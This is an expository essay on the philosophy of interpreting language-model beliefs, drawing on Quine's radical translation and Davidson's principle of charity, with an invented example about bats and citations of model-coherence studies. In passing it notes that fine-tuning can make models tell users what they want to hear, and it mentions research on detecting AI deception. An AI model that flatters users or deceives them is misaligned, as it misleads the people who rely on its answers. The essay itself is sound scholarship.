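# Can a system's beliefs be read off its outputs without projecting the interpreter's own standards of rationality?

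## Beliefs, outputs and three kinds of projection

In philosophy of mind and language, interpretation is working out what someone believes, wants and means from what they say and do. The twentieth-century American philosophers W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson asked how an interpreter could do this starting without a dictionary, a shared history or any idea of the speaker's opinions. Davidson held that such an interpreter must assume from the outset that the speaker's beliefs are mostly consistent and mostly true, a rule called the principle of charity. But the interpreter can judge consistency and truth only by their own standards, so some of the beliefs they attribute to the speaker may come from themselves instead.

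The same difficulty arises for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They produce fluent sentences about nearly everything. Researchers who want to know whether a model is honest, or what it is likely to do next, often begin by trying to work out what it believes.

### Four answers about bats

Suppose a language model gives four responses, each in a fresh conversation so that none can influence another. When a user asks whether bats are blind, it correctly answers no. In a bedtime story set in a cave, it writes in the narrator's voice that the bats cannot see the children, because bats are blind. When a user asks how probable it is that bats are blind, it answers 70%. When another user asks how probable it is that bats are not blind, it answers 50%. What does the model believe about whether bats are blind?

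The obvious interpretation is that the model believes bats can see. It answered no to a direct question, the story is only fiction, and the model may be bad at percentages. This interpretation assumes that believers say what they think when asked plainly, but need not do so in fiction. That is a fair assumption about most people most of the time, though there are exceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) mentions a Muscovite in 1937 who thinks Stalin's purges are wrong and keeps quiet about it. Someone with that example in mind could conclude instead that the model's makers taught it to give approved answers to direct questions, and that its real opinion comes out in the story and in the 70%. This second interpretation assumes that believers with something to hide reveal it when their guard is down.

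A compromise is to say that the model believes to a degree of about 60% that bats are blind. This assumes that a single number lies behind both percentages and that the wording of the questions distorted it. Even the more cautious-sounding answer, that the model has no belief about bats at all, assumes that anything with an opinion keeps it from one question to the next. People do not always do this. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, describe "fragmented" models of human belief, in which a person stores beliefs in separate compartments and can revise one without changing a logically related belief in another. Such a believer could hold both that bats are blind and that they are not.

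The bats example is invented, and the best current models would be unlikely to give those percentages. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) asked seven recent models for the probabilities of alternatives that together cover every possibility, using a separate call for each alternative. Every model's median total was within 0.02 of 1, whereas the bats answers add up to 1.2. Potash found inconsistency only with a harder test, which compared a model's direct estimate of an event's probability with the estimate implied by its answers about a hidden cause. Four of the seven models gave inconsistent answers on this test, one of them only slightly, even after Potash allowed for the effects of rewording.

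Cruder mismatches occur in other models. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, gave the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B 480 pairs, each made up of a statement and its negation. When the model wrote out its probabilities, each pair's sum differed from 1 by 0.122 on average. When the researchers instead used the probability that the model assigned to "yes" as the first word of its answer, the average difference was 0.293, and the model rejected both the statement and its negation in 196 of the pairs. Models also do what the storytelling half of the case describes. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, start from the fact that a model will state that the Earth orbits the Sun and then, in the role of Aristotle, assert the opposite.

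### Belief, desire and credence

In philosophy, to believe something is to take it to be true. This doesn't require conviction or reflection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the examples of believing that we have heads and that a coffee mug is on the desk. Belief is a propositional attitude, meaning a state directed at a proposition, which is something that can be true or false. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition.

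Desire is also a propositional attitude, and it can have the same proposition as its object as a belief does. The two differ in what is sometimes called direction of fit. A belief ought to match the world, so someone who believes that bats are blind is mistaken, while someone who wishes that bats were blind has only failed to get what they wanted. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that this difference matters for machines, because a system that believes a war has broken out is very different from one that has a war as its goal. An investigator who learned only that the concept of war was active inside the system could not tell which it was.

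Belief also comes in degrees. A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a number from 0 to 1, so that someone with a credence of 0.25 in rain today thinks the chance of rain is one in four. Credences are coherent when they obey the axioms of probability, one consequence of which is that the credences in a claim and in its negation add up to 1:

P(bats are blind) + P(bats are not blind) = 1

A practical argument supports this requirement. Suppose someone has credence 0.7 that bats are blind and 0.5 that they are not, and will pay whatever a bet is worth according to those credences. They will pay 70 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if bats are blind, and 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if they are not. Exactly one ticket wins, so they spend $1.20 to collect $1 and lose 20 cents whether or not bats are blind. For beliefs without numbers, coherence is logical consistency.

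### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) uses the example "New Orleans is in", after which a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one. A further step, called sampling, picks a token according to these probabilities and adds it to the text. The model then repeats the computation on the longer sequence.

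Since the model usually picks each token partly by chance, the same question can receive different answers. If the model in the bats case gives "No" a probability of 0.8 and "Yes" a probability of 0.2, about one user in five will read that bats are blind. Those figures are probabilities for the next token, whereas the 70% is text that the model generated token by token. Neither is a credence just because it is a number between 0 and 1.

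The probabilities come from training, which has two main stages. In pretraining, an algorithm goes through text from websites, books and other sources, often trillions of words, and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it, so that the token that actually came next becomes more probable. Such text will include people correcting the myth about bats as well as stories and turns of phrase that repeat it, and a good predictor has to be able to continue both. Developers then train the model further on example conversations and on answers that people have ranked, so that it produces more of the kind those people prefer. Herrmann and Levinstein write that models get better at "telling users what they want to hear". Either stage could have contributed to the flat "no", and we can't tell how much from the word alone.

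Some critics infer from all this that a language model cannot have beliefs, because all it does is predict tokens. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call this inference the redescription fallacy. Critics who make it overlook the later training and mistake the objective that shaped a system for a full description of what the system does. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this with evolution, which favoured whatever helped our ancestors leave descendants and, as a by-product, left us able to track the truth in at least some domains. This reply rebuts a quick argument against machine belief but doesn't show that language models have beliefs, and Herrmann and Levinstein are open to the possibility that the models have nothing that should be called beliefs.

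### Truth, form and concepts

Projection is attributing to a system a truth, a consistency or a concept that comes from the interpreter and not from the evidence.

Projection of truth happens when an interpreter credits the system with what the interpreter knows. Two readers could interpret the four transcripts differently if one knows that bats can see and the other grew up with the myth that they are blind. The well-informed reader will tend to take the "no" as the model's opinion and explain the other answers away. The misinformed reader can just as easily take the story and the 70% as the opinion and treat the "no" as a slip. Since they have the same evidence, their disagreement comes from their own beliefs about bats. Projecting truth often does little harm, because a model trained on largely accurate text gets many things right. It does harm when the system is wrong or when nobody yet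 knows the answer, which is when an investigator most needs an independent reading.

Projection of form means crediting the system with beliefs that fit together. An interpreter who settles on 60% for the bats does this. So does one who sees a model assert that bats are mammals and that mammals suckle their young, and records, without asking the model, that it believes bats suckle their young. The inference is valid, but the interpreter drew it. Not all known believers are consistent, either. Li and colleagues cite psychological research finding that when people judge the probabilities of three or more possibilities that together cover every case, those probabilities tend to add up to more than one.

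Projection of concepts is the assumption that a system divides the world as we do. Millière and Buckner discuss a state in a frog's nervous system that is set off by flies and occasionally by bees. An observer who sees the frog react to a bee will naturally think it has mistaken the bee for a fly, but if the state stands for "fly or bee", the frog has made no mistake. Certain marine bacteria raise the same puzzle. They contain tiny magnets and swim towards magnetic north, which in the northern hemisphere leads them down, away from surface water whose oxygen is toxic to them. Watching them swim north does not settle whether the magnets indicate north or oxygen-poor water. On the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, the answer depends on the function of the magnets, which favours the water.

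A language model could likewise have an inner state that is associated with the word "blind" but does not distinguish being unable to see from navigating by sound. Reporting that such a model believes bats are blind would attribute to it a distinction it does not make. Such errors are hard to notice because an interpreter has to write the attribution in some language and will normally use their own. Chalmers allows that some of a system's attitudes may have contents that none of our sentences express, and suggests that we may need new notation to record them.

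### What makes an attribution correct

Whether projection is always a mistake depends on what having a belief consists in, and there philosophers disagree.

Interpretivism is the view that to have a belief is to be correctly interpretable as having it, given one's behaviour. Its best-known modern form comes from the American philosopher Daniel Dennett. If Heddy boards up her windows, stocks up on provisions and makes certain phone calls, attributing to her the belief that a hurricane may be coming captures a pattern in her behaviour that a purely physical description would miss. For Dennett, having the belief is nothing more than fitting such a pattern. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) explains the view with the example of someone buying a cup of coffee. Describing the purchase in terms of the buyer's cells would be far more complex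 than mentioning a desire for coffee, and the gain in accuracy would not make up for the complexity. On this view, the model's belief about bats is whatever the best interpretation of all its actual and possible answers attributes to it. Dennett and Davidson both accept that if two interpretations do equally well, there may be no fact about which is right.

Representationalism is the view that to have a belief is to have an inner state with the right content and causal role. Suppose Kai reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites, doesn't think about it for days, and then mentions it to his daughter. For a representationalist, the belief is what Kai kept in memory, and the remark is one of its effects. Schwitzgebel (2022), in *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective*, calls this probably the dominant view among philosophers, though he favours a rival. On this view, the model's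 four answers about bats are evidence of its inner states. To believe that bats are blind, or that they are not, the model must contain a state with that content and rely on it as a believer would. Researchers look for such states with probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, apply this test to language models. They find good evidence of inner representations but doubt that these amount to full beliefs, partly because a model's outputs vary so much with the prompt.

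Interpretivists and representationalists would disagree about an imaginary alien, Rudolfo, who steps out of a spacecraft and becomes a tax lawyer, a football fan and an activist for the Democratic Party. An interpretivist will say that Rudolfo believes a field goal is worth three points, whatever is in his head. A representationalist would withdraw that claim if Rudolfo's head turned out to contain no representations.

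In this dispute, it is easy to confuse the question of how we find out what a system believes with the question of what makes the attribution correct. Tree rings are evidence of a tree's age but do not make it old, whereas sales are what make a book a bestseller. Representationalists think of belief as like the tree's age. Behaviour is evidence of it, and an interpreter who reads their own opinions into that evidence has measured badly. Interpretivists think of belief as more like being a bestseller. They hold that the standards of good interpretation help to determine what the system believes, so they cannot dismiss everything the interpreter contributes as error, and they have to explain which standards count and why.

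Research on language models draws on both pictures. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) follows Dennett: a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by supposing that it does. The paper also reports how hard it is to tell whether a change of context has altered a model's beliefs or only led it to play a role. But if prediction is all there is to belief, a new belief can differ from a role only if the difference shows up somewhere in behaviour. Sturgeon and colleagues use "belief" as shorthand for a mixture of what probes read from the model's activations, how often the model defends a claim under challenge, and whether it reasons from the claim afterwards. They found that prompting a model to play a historical figure changed what it said but barely changed the probe readings. A representationalist can take this as a sign that the model's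 beliefs did not change, while a strict interpretivist would want to know what else the model was disposed to say.

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, sets the second question aside by speaking of "quasi-beliefs", which a system has if its behaviour is interpretable in the right way, whether or not that amounts to real belief. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, address the question directly. They argue that scientists who attribute credences to language models mean to describe literal facts about the model, and note that these scientists support their attributions with experiments. This argument concerns what the scientists are claiming and leaves open whether the claims are true. Keeling and Street distrust all three of the usual methods: asking the model for its confidence, counting how often it repeats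 an answer, and reading off its token probabilities. On their account, the statement that the model has a credence of 0.7 that bats are blind is a factual claim, but the 70% in the transcript is poor evidence for it.

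## Quine: translating from scratch and imposing our logic

Anyone who asks a chatbot about bats already shares a language with it, so they rarely notice how much they assume when interpreting its answers. In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) imagined a linguist who must work out the language of a people no outsider has ever visited, without a dictionary, an interpreter or a related language. He called this radical translation. The linguist can observe only what is happening around the speakers and how they respond. Quine admitted that real linguists can usually find a chain of interpreters, but the extreme case helps to separate what the evidence establishes from what the linguist adds.

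### Finding yes and no

A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist writes down "Rabbit", or "Lo, a rabbit", as a first guess, but can't confirm it just by listening to more remarks. Suppose the language has separate sentences meaning "Animal", "White" and "Rabbit". A white rabbit would justify all three, but people volunteer one remark at a time, so the linguist will end up with a separate list of occasions for each sentence. The linguist has to ask whether someone who said "Rabbit" would also have agreed to "Animal".

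To question speakers, the linguist must be able to recognise yes and no. Gestures are a poor guide; Quine notes that Turkish ones are nearly the reverse of his own. Suppose speakers keep answering "Evet" and "Yok". The linguist can repeat their own remarks back to them and see which word they use, or answer their remarks with each word in turn and see which disturbs them less. If the results favour "Evet", the linguist takes it to mean yes, and reconsiders if later work based on that guess goes badly. So before translating any sentences, the linguist has assumed that speakers are mostly sincere and will usually agree with what they have just said.

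### Stimulus meaning

The linguist can now ask "Gavagai?" in many situations and record the answers, which are evidence of what Quine calls the sentence's stimulus meaning for a speaker. It consists of two sets, the stimulations that would prompt the speaker to assent to the sentence and those that would prompt dissent. A visual stimulation is a pattern of light reaching the eye over a short time. Quine chose patterns of light instead of rabbits because a speaker would also assent when shown a convincing fake, and might not assent when shown a real rabbit in bad light.

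A stimulation "prompts" assent to a sentence only if the speaker would say no after some other stimulation and then switch to yes after this one. A clear view of a rabbit passes this test for "Gavagai". But if a sentence means that someone is away tracking a giraffe, speakers may assent to it all day, whatever is in front of them, so what they see doesn't prompt their assent.

The linguist translates "Gavagai" as "Rabbit" because the two sentences have roughly, though not exactly, the same stimulus meaning. For example, a speaker who saw rabbits nearby a minute ago may say yes to a movement in the grass that the linguist wouldn't recognise as a rabbit. Quine also imagines a local rabbit-fly, which helps everyone except the linguist to recognise a half-hidden rabbit. He thought that no experiment could settle whether the fly is part of what "Gavagai" means or just something the speakers know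 about rabbits, because their answers would be the same either way. This makes it hard to read beliefs off speech, since what people assent to depends on what the sentence means as well as on what they believe. Davidson later put this problem at the centre of his own account.

Background knowledge affects speakers' responses to some sentences less than others. A speaker needs little more than a look to answer "Red?", but the sight of a man's face will prompt a yes to "Bachelor?" only from someone who knows he is unmarried. Quine calls a sentence observational to the extent that its stimulus meaning is the same for different speakers. "Red" is highly observational, "Rabbit" slightly less so, and "Bachelor" hardly at all.

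He later revised this definition because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, it required comparing stimulations between people, and no two people have the same sensory nerves. On his final account, a sentence is observational if the occasions that lead one member of the community to assent to it also lead the others to assent. This works only if people judge similarity in much the same way, which Quine thought evolution could explain. An interpreter of something without that evolutionary history could not assume such agreement.

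Even with an easy sentence, the linguist relies on more than the speakers' answers. Quine says that in practice the expectation that people in rabbit country will have a short expression for rabbits "counts overwhelmingly". The linguist tries a couple of situations that might rule out "White" and "Animal", settles on "Rabbit", and tends to attribute later mismatches to interference.

### Translating "not" and "and"

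Quine thought the linguist could identify some logical words from patterns of assent and dissent alone. A construction expresses negation if adding it to any short sentence that speakers assent to makes them dissent, and vice versa. It expresses "and" if they assent to the compound exactly when they assent to both parts. It expresses "or" if they dissent from the compound exactly when they dissent from both parts. The test sentences must be short because long ones confuse people.

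The French philosopher Lucien Lévy-Bruhl described some peoples as "prelogical", though he eventually gave up the doctrine. Suppose a traveller reports that certain people accept statements of the form "p and not p". To translate a statement this way, the traveller must have identified a word for "and" and a word for "not". If the word for "and" passes its test, people who accept the statement will assent to both p and "not p". If the word for "not" passes its test, people who assent to "not p" will dissent from p. They would therefore have to assent to p and dissent from it at the same time. If they do accept the statement, the traveller has probably mistranslated one of the words, and, as Quine writes, "better translation imposes our logic upon them".

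People do the same with speakers of familiar languages. Word for word, the Spanish "No hay nada" is "There is not nothing", but a sensible translator treats the two negative words as a single negative. When an English speaker answers a question with "Yes and no", listeners assume that the question has two senses. Dismissing the language model's blind bats as fiction avoids a contradiction in a similar way. Quine's explanation is that "one's interlocutor's silliness, beyond a certain point, is less likely than bad ...". In a footnote, he compares this with the philosopher Neil Wilson's "principle of charity", a rule for taking a name to refer to whatever makes the most statements true. Davidson later used the phrase for a much broader rule.

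Quine's remark about silliness is about what is likely, so it allows exceptions. He considers a community that firmly accepts a sentence the linguist has translated as "All rabbits are men reincarnate". The linguist should be suspicious of this translation but may keep it if the alternatives would make the rest of the dictionary and grammar much more complicated.

The tests for logical words are stricter but cover less. They do not identify "all" and "some", because whether all Fs are Gs depends on which things the words F and G apply to, and stimulus meaning leaves that open. They also don't rule out speakers having beliefs that conflict in ways they haven't noticed. A linguist who follows Quine has no reason to assume that speakers believe every logical consequence of what they accept.

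Quine answers the worry that imposing logic on speakers projects the form of the translator's own reasoning onto them. He says a translator would beg the question of whether they are prelogical only "if there were a question to beg". Until the translator has identified a word for "and", there is no contradiction for anyone to accept. If none of the speakers' words passed the test for "and", they would lack a word for it rather than use one illogically.

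This reply is less reassuring when the interpreter thinks they already know the language. The model that Li and colleagues tested often rejected both a statement and its negation. By Quine's test, it was not using "not" to express negation in those cases. The test allows for confusion, so an interpreter could still treat the word as negation and call the answers mistakes. But the interpreter would then be relying on how English speakers use "not", since the model's answers in those cases don't fit that reading.

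### Rabbits and undetached rabbit parts

Observation sentences and logical words make up only a small part of a language. To translate the rest, the linguist divides what people say into recurring pieces and matches them with English words and constructions. Quine calls these matches analytical hypotheses and argues that they go beyond anything the speakers' behaviour could establish. Together they produce a translation manual, a dictionary and grammar that covers infinitely many sentences.

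In Quine's example, speakers assent to the sentence "Gavagai" when they see a rabbit. The word "gavagai" could apply to rabbits, to undetached rabbit parts, such as an ear that is still on the animal, or to brief stages of a rabbit's life. The speakers' answers would be the same in each case, because anyone who sees a rabbit also sees its parts and a stage of its life. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at part of one.

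A natural suggestion is to point to a rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and ask, "Is this gavagai the same as that gavagai?" The answer should be yes if gavagais are rabbits and no if they are rabbit parts. But to ask the question, the linguist must already have decided which of the speakers' expressions means "is the same as". A rival linguist could translate that expression as "is part of the same rabbit as", with these results:

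| | First manual | Second manual |
|---|---|---|
| Translation of "gavagai" | rabbit | undetached rabbit part |
| Translation of the expression for sameness | is the same as | is part of the same rabbit as |
| Answer when the linguist points to one rabbit's ear and foot | yes | yes |
| Answer when the linguist points to two different rabbits | no | no |

Asking how many gavagais there are won't settle it either, because the rival linguist can also change the translation of plurals and number words. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes how Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor developed this objection. Christopher Hookway and Mark Richard replied that a translator can always make more adjustments, however odd the result. Quine agreed that linguists would prefer to match a short word with a whole animal. He regarded this preference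 as a rule linguists follow when they translate, and thought it a mistake to treat it as a law about how people speak.

In later work he gave a more general argument, which doesn't depend on rabbits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it using a proxy function, *f*, that pairs every object with a different one. For a physical object, the partner could be everything in space and time except that object. Now reinterpret each name so that it refers to the partner of its original object, and reinterpret each predicate P as a new predicate P\* such that:

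P\*(*f*(*a*)) is true if and only if P(*a*) is true

On this interpretation, "Fido is a dog" is about everything except Fido, and "is a dog" applies to anything that consists of everything except some dog. The two changes cancel out, so the sentence is true in the same circumstances as before. Quine called this a "trivial proof" that what words refer to is indeterminate.

Quine named this result the inscrutability of reference. It makes the worry about projecting concepts precise. An interpreter can know exactly when a speaker would assent to "Gavagai" and still be relying on their own language when describing the speaker's beliefs as being about rabbits.

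### When whole sentences differ

The two manuals agree about when "Gavagai" is true as a sentence and disagree only about what its parts refer to. Quine also made the stronger claim that two manuals could fit everything the speakers would ever be disposed to say and still translate some whole sentences quite differently. One translation might even be true and the other false, as long as no stimulation would encourage the speakers to assent to either. This indeterminacy of whole sentences matters more for belief, because two interpreters with the same evidence could disagree about whether a speaker's opinion was true.

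The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out Quine's later argument for this claim. Suppose two scientific theories, A and B, make the same predictions about everything observable but differ about what can't be observed. A translator who believes A meets a foreign scientist and matches all the scientist's observation sentences with her own. She could interpret the scientist as believing A, but the observation sentences fit B just as well. She may find B too strange to believe herself, but that doesn't show the scientist rejects it.

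According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a weakness of the argument is that a good translation must preserve more than the links between sentences and observations. Accepting one theoretical sentence makes a person more likely to accept certain others, and the translation should reflect this too. It is unclear whether two translation manuals could both do this and still disagree about whole sentences. There are no examples, except perhaps very artificial ones, and Quine eventually called the claim that they could a "conjecture". In *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy*, Bostrom argues that indeterminacy is a matter of degree and that the degree is probably not very high. The case for the inscrutability of reference is much stronger.

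### Chomsky's objection

The linguist Noam Chomsky thought Quine was making too much of an ordinary difficulty. Any set of observations is compatible with more than one theory, which philosophers call underdetermination, but nobody concludes that there are no facts about trees or tables. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chomsky asked why translation should be any different. He also doubted the value of describing a language as a collection of dispositions. In *Quine's Empirical Assumptions* (1969), he called setting up such a "complex of dispositions to respond" a "pointless step" because, as far as anyone knew, the complex had no interesting properties.

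Quine answered that Chomsky had missed the point. He agreed that evidence underdetermines physics. But once scientists have chosen a physical theory, he argued, they can treat it as settling the facts about the world. Translators could know all those facts and still have more than one acceptable manual. Quine also held that there can be no real difference without a physical difference, so if two manuals fit all the physical facts equally well, neither is uniquely correct. The argument does not cover the linguist's first guess that the sentence "Gavagai" matches "Rabbit", which is an ordinary hypothesis and could be wrong.

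The reply depends on which physical facts are relevant. A bilingual speaker's brain might contain a definite way of pairing sentences in the two languages. Quine accepts this but says that another bilingual's brain could contain a different pairing even if both speakers used each language in exactly the same way. This rules out an appeal to the brain only if a speaker's dispositions to use language are all that can make a translation correct. Representationalists can reject that assumption and hold that two interpretations could predict the same speech while one describes the speaker's inner states better.

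Others, including John Searle, object that indeterminacy would apply to a person's own words too, so there would be no fact about what someone meant by "rabbit" even when talking to themselves. These critics find that unacceptable. Quine still thought communication was possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that he judged its success by how smoothly conversation went, and more than one translation might pass that test. Philosophers also dispute whether this leaves any facts about belief.

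### Reporting a belief as playing a part

In section 45 of the book, Quine turns to reports of what people say and believe. Some are straightforward. If we ignore lying, "He believes there is a rabbit there" can mean that the man would assent to some sentence with the same stimulus meaning for him as "There's a rabbit" has for us. A similar account could even work for a dog that reacts to rabbits in the right way. But this approach becomes less useful as sentences depend less on what is happening at the time.

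To explain what we do in other cases, Quine compares two ways of reporting speech. Quoting someone's exact words is almost like reporting a bird call. To report what they said in our own words, we use their remarks and other clues to imagine their state of mind, pretend to be in it, and say what would then come naturally to us. Quine calls this "an essentially dramatic act". When we report a belief, there may be no remark to start from, so we have to imagine both what we would say and the situation in which we would say it. We do this even with animals, as when we put a mouse's fear of a cat into words.

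When we imagine ourselves in a speaker's position to report her beliefs, it is hard to know how much of our own knowledge to keep. Suppose a witness says that the man next door stole her bicycle, without knowing that he is the mayor. A detective who wants to identify the suspect might reasonably report that she believes the mayor stole it. The same report would mislead a journalist who wants to know whether she meant to accuse a politician. On Quine's view, a belief report can be true for one purpose and false for another, and sometimes we cannot say whether it is true or false even when we know all the circumstances.

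Quine connects this with the nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano's claim that we can't explain talk of beliefs and other attitudes in terms that don't already involve them. If we explain "gavagai" as the word speakers apply to everything they believe to be a rabbit, we have to decide whether their beliefs are about rabbits or rabbit parts, which raises the same problem as translating the word. Quine concluded that a separate science of the mind would have no foundation, though Brentano's claim could also be taken to show that we need one. When the aim is "limning the true and ultimate structure of reality", he would allow descriptions of organisms' physical make-up and behaviour, including their exact words, but no propositional attitudes. He still thought people needed to talk about beliefs in everyday life.

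Comparing belief reports to acting doesn't justify this conclusion by itself, because imagining oneself in someone else's position could be a good way to discover a belief they really have. To rule that out, Quine must also claim that the facts don't settle the choice between different reports.

His later view was more moderate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he accepted that most belief reports are factual, and that the state of a person's nervous system makes them true. He still kept them out of his strict description of reality because the same form of words can produce reports that nothing makes true or false. His example was belief in "the essential nobility of man", which can be hard to tell apart from lip service. In such cases, he thought, there is no fact about whether the person really believes it.

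## Davidson: solving for belief and meaning together

Quine kept beliefs out of his strict description of reality, but his student Donald Davidson gave them a central place. He argued that nobody can work out what a speaker's sentences mean without also working out what the speaker believes, so an interpreter starting from scratch has to do both at once. He called this task radical interpretation.

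Suppose Kurt, whose language we don't know, looks out of a window and says "Es regnet". If we knew that the sentence meant that it was raining, we could infer that Kurt believes it is raining, and if we knew he was expressing that belief, we could infer what the sentence meant. But we know neither. He might mean that it is snowing, having mistaken the rain for snow, or that the washing is getting wet, wrongly believing that he left it outside. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* quotes Davidson's description of a speaker's acceptance of a sentence as a "vector of two forces", meaning and belief. One observation of Kurt is not enough to determine either. Davidson knew a similar problem from decision theory, where a choice depends on both what people want and what they expect.

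### Holding a sentence true

Davidson lets the interpreter begin with evidence about which sentences a speaker holds true, that is, believes to be true. We can often tell that people hold a sentence true without knowing what it means, as when we see strangers nod at a remark in Finnish and don't speak the language.

Davidson's interpreter starts from the sentences a speaker holds true, which is more than Quine allowed his linguist, who had only assent and dissent. Holding a sentence true is already a kind of belief, so Davidson doesn't explain belief in non-mental terms. He uses this one simple belief about each sentence to discover the speaker's beliefs about everything else. Ludwig (2011) explains in *Donald Davidson* that Davidson assumes that behaviour reveals which sentences a speaker holds true, and that for nearly every belief, the speaker holds true some sentence that expresses it.

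The subject must therefore be able to put most of its beliefs into words, and the interpreter must be able to recognise when it is sincere. An actor in a storm scene can say "Es regnet" without holding it true. Similarly, if a language model writes in a bedtime story that bats are blind, an interpreter has to decide whether the model was asserting this before using the sentence as evidence.

### What the interpreter is trying to build

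Quine's linguist wanted a manual that matched foreign sentences with familiar ones. Davidson thought this was not enough for understanding, because someone could know that two sentences match without understanding either of them. His interpreter wants a theory that gives the conditions under which each of the speaker's sentences is true:

"Es regnet" is true in German if and only if it is raining.

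Philosophers call this a T-sentence. It names a German sentence on the left and uses an English one on the right to talk about the weather. The idea comes from the logician Alfred Tarski, who showed how to define truth for a formal language with a theory that yields a T-sentence for every sentence in it. Tarski assumed that the right-hand side translated the left. Davidson's interpreter cannot assume this, because she is still trying to find a translation. Davidson therefore reversed Tarski's procedure, taking truth as already understood and using it to explain meaning.

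People learn a language in a finite time and can then understand any number of new sentences, so the theory must derive its T-sentences from a finite stock of rules about words. A small part of a theory for German might contain these rules:

- "Schnee" refers to snow.
- "ist weiss" applies to white things.
- A sentence made of a name followed by a predicate is true if and only if the predicate applies to what the name refers to.
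- Two sentences joined by "und" make a true sentence if and only if both are true.

The first three rules together imply that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. The rule for "und" then covers an unlimited number of longer sentences.

A T-sentence can be true and still give the wrong meaning. Because snow is white and grass is green, "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if grass is green. Anyone who relied on this T-sentence would think that Germans talking about snow were expressing opinions about grass. Davidson's first answer was that a theory has to work for the whole language. A theory that produced this T-sentence by making "Schnee" refer to grass would fail as soon as someone pointed at snow and said "Das ist Schnee".

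That answer did not deal with a subtler kind of bad theory. As Ludwig explains, critics pointed out that the rule for any predicate can include an extra condition that is always true. On such a theory, "Marie schläft" is true if and only if Marie is asleep and 2 + 2 = 4. The extra condition never changes whether the sentence counts as true, but it makes arithmetic part of the meaning of every remark about sleep. Davidson responded by requiring a causal connection between the condition in the T-sentence and speakers' acceptance of the sentence. People accept "Marie schläft" because they see Marie asleep, not because 2 + 2 = 4.

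Eelink (2014), in *Davidson on belief, truth, and the sceptic*, doubts that even this is enough. Since water is H2O, a theory could include the T-sentence "'This is water' is true if and only if this is H2O." H2O also causes people to accept the sentence "This is water." But a speaker who has never heard of hydrogen doesn't believe that a glass of water contains H2O. An interpreter who used this theory to report the speaker's beliefs would project her own concepts onto the speaker, even though every T-sentence she relied on was true.

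### From rain to "Es regnet"

Davidson described the interpreter's procedure in *Radical Interpretation* (1973). The interpreter first looks for logical structure, using sentences that speakers always or never accept and patterns in their inferences. She then turns to sentences that speakers accept or reject depending on what is happening around them. Last, she interprets words further from observation, such as "bachelor", through their connections with sentences she already understands.

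"Es regnet" belongs to the middle stage. The interpreter begins by recording particular occasions:

(E) Kurt belongs to the German speech community, he holds "Es regnet" true on Saturday at noon, and it is raining near him on Saturday at noon.

After enough observations, on dry days as well as wet ones, she generalises:

(GE) German speakers hold "Es regnet" true at a given time if and only if it is raining near them at that time.

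She takes this generalisation to support a T-sentence:

(T) "Es regnet" is true when a German speaker says it at a given time if and only if it is raining near the speaker at that time.

The important change comes between (GE) and (T), where "hold true" becomes "is true". The observations alone do not justify this change, because they would be the same if "Es regnet" meant that the weather was dry and German speakers were wrong about the weather every time they looked. The interpreter rejects this possibility because she assumes that people are mostly right about such things.

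Earlier steps also make assumptions about the subject. (E) treats Kurt as a member of a community that shares a language, but Eelink points out that an interpreter must already have done some interpreting to know that two people mean the same thing by a sentence. Davidson later concentrated on single speakers, which assumes that a speaker's words keep their meanings long enough for a pattern to emerge. (GE) requires the subject's responses to vary with surroundings that the interpreter can also observe. A language model that receives only text doesn't respond to rain outside the building, so its interpreter would have to start from something else.

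### Coherence and correspondence

In *Three Varieties of Knowledge* (1991), Davidson divided the principle of charity into two. Under the principle of coherence, an interpreter should look for some logical consistency in the speaker's thought. Under the principle of correspondence, she should assume that the speaker is reacting to whatever the interpreter would react to in the same situation.

The interpreter first relies on coherence when she looks for logical words. Quine's tests could identify "and" and "not" but could not settle which words mean "all" and "some". Davidson's interpreter needs all four to build her theory, so she assumes that the speaker's language has the structure of her own logic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, this is partly why he found less indeterminacy than Quine did. But her method rules out some interpretations in advance,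 without any new fact about the speaker. Later, coherence also gives her a reason to avoid interpretations on which Kurt constantly contradicts himself.

Correspondence justifies the step from (GE) to (T), and it also affects which features of a scene the interpreter records. When someone says "Gavagai" as a rabbit runs past, the causes of the remark include the light reaching the speaker's eye, the rabbit and, further back, the rabbit's birth. The interpreter picks the rabbit because that is what she would have noticed. She assumes that she and the speaker notice similar things and group them in similar ways.

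Neither principle requires speakers to be right all the time. Davidson wanted the interpreter to interpret them as right "when plausibly possible". Suppose they usually say "Gavagai" when they see a rabbit but sometimes say it when a hare runs past. The interpreter could count them as right every time by taking the word to cover both animals. But Eelink suggests that if there is good evidence that they can tell hares from rabbits, it may be more reasonable to say that they have made a mistake.

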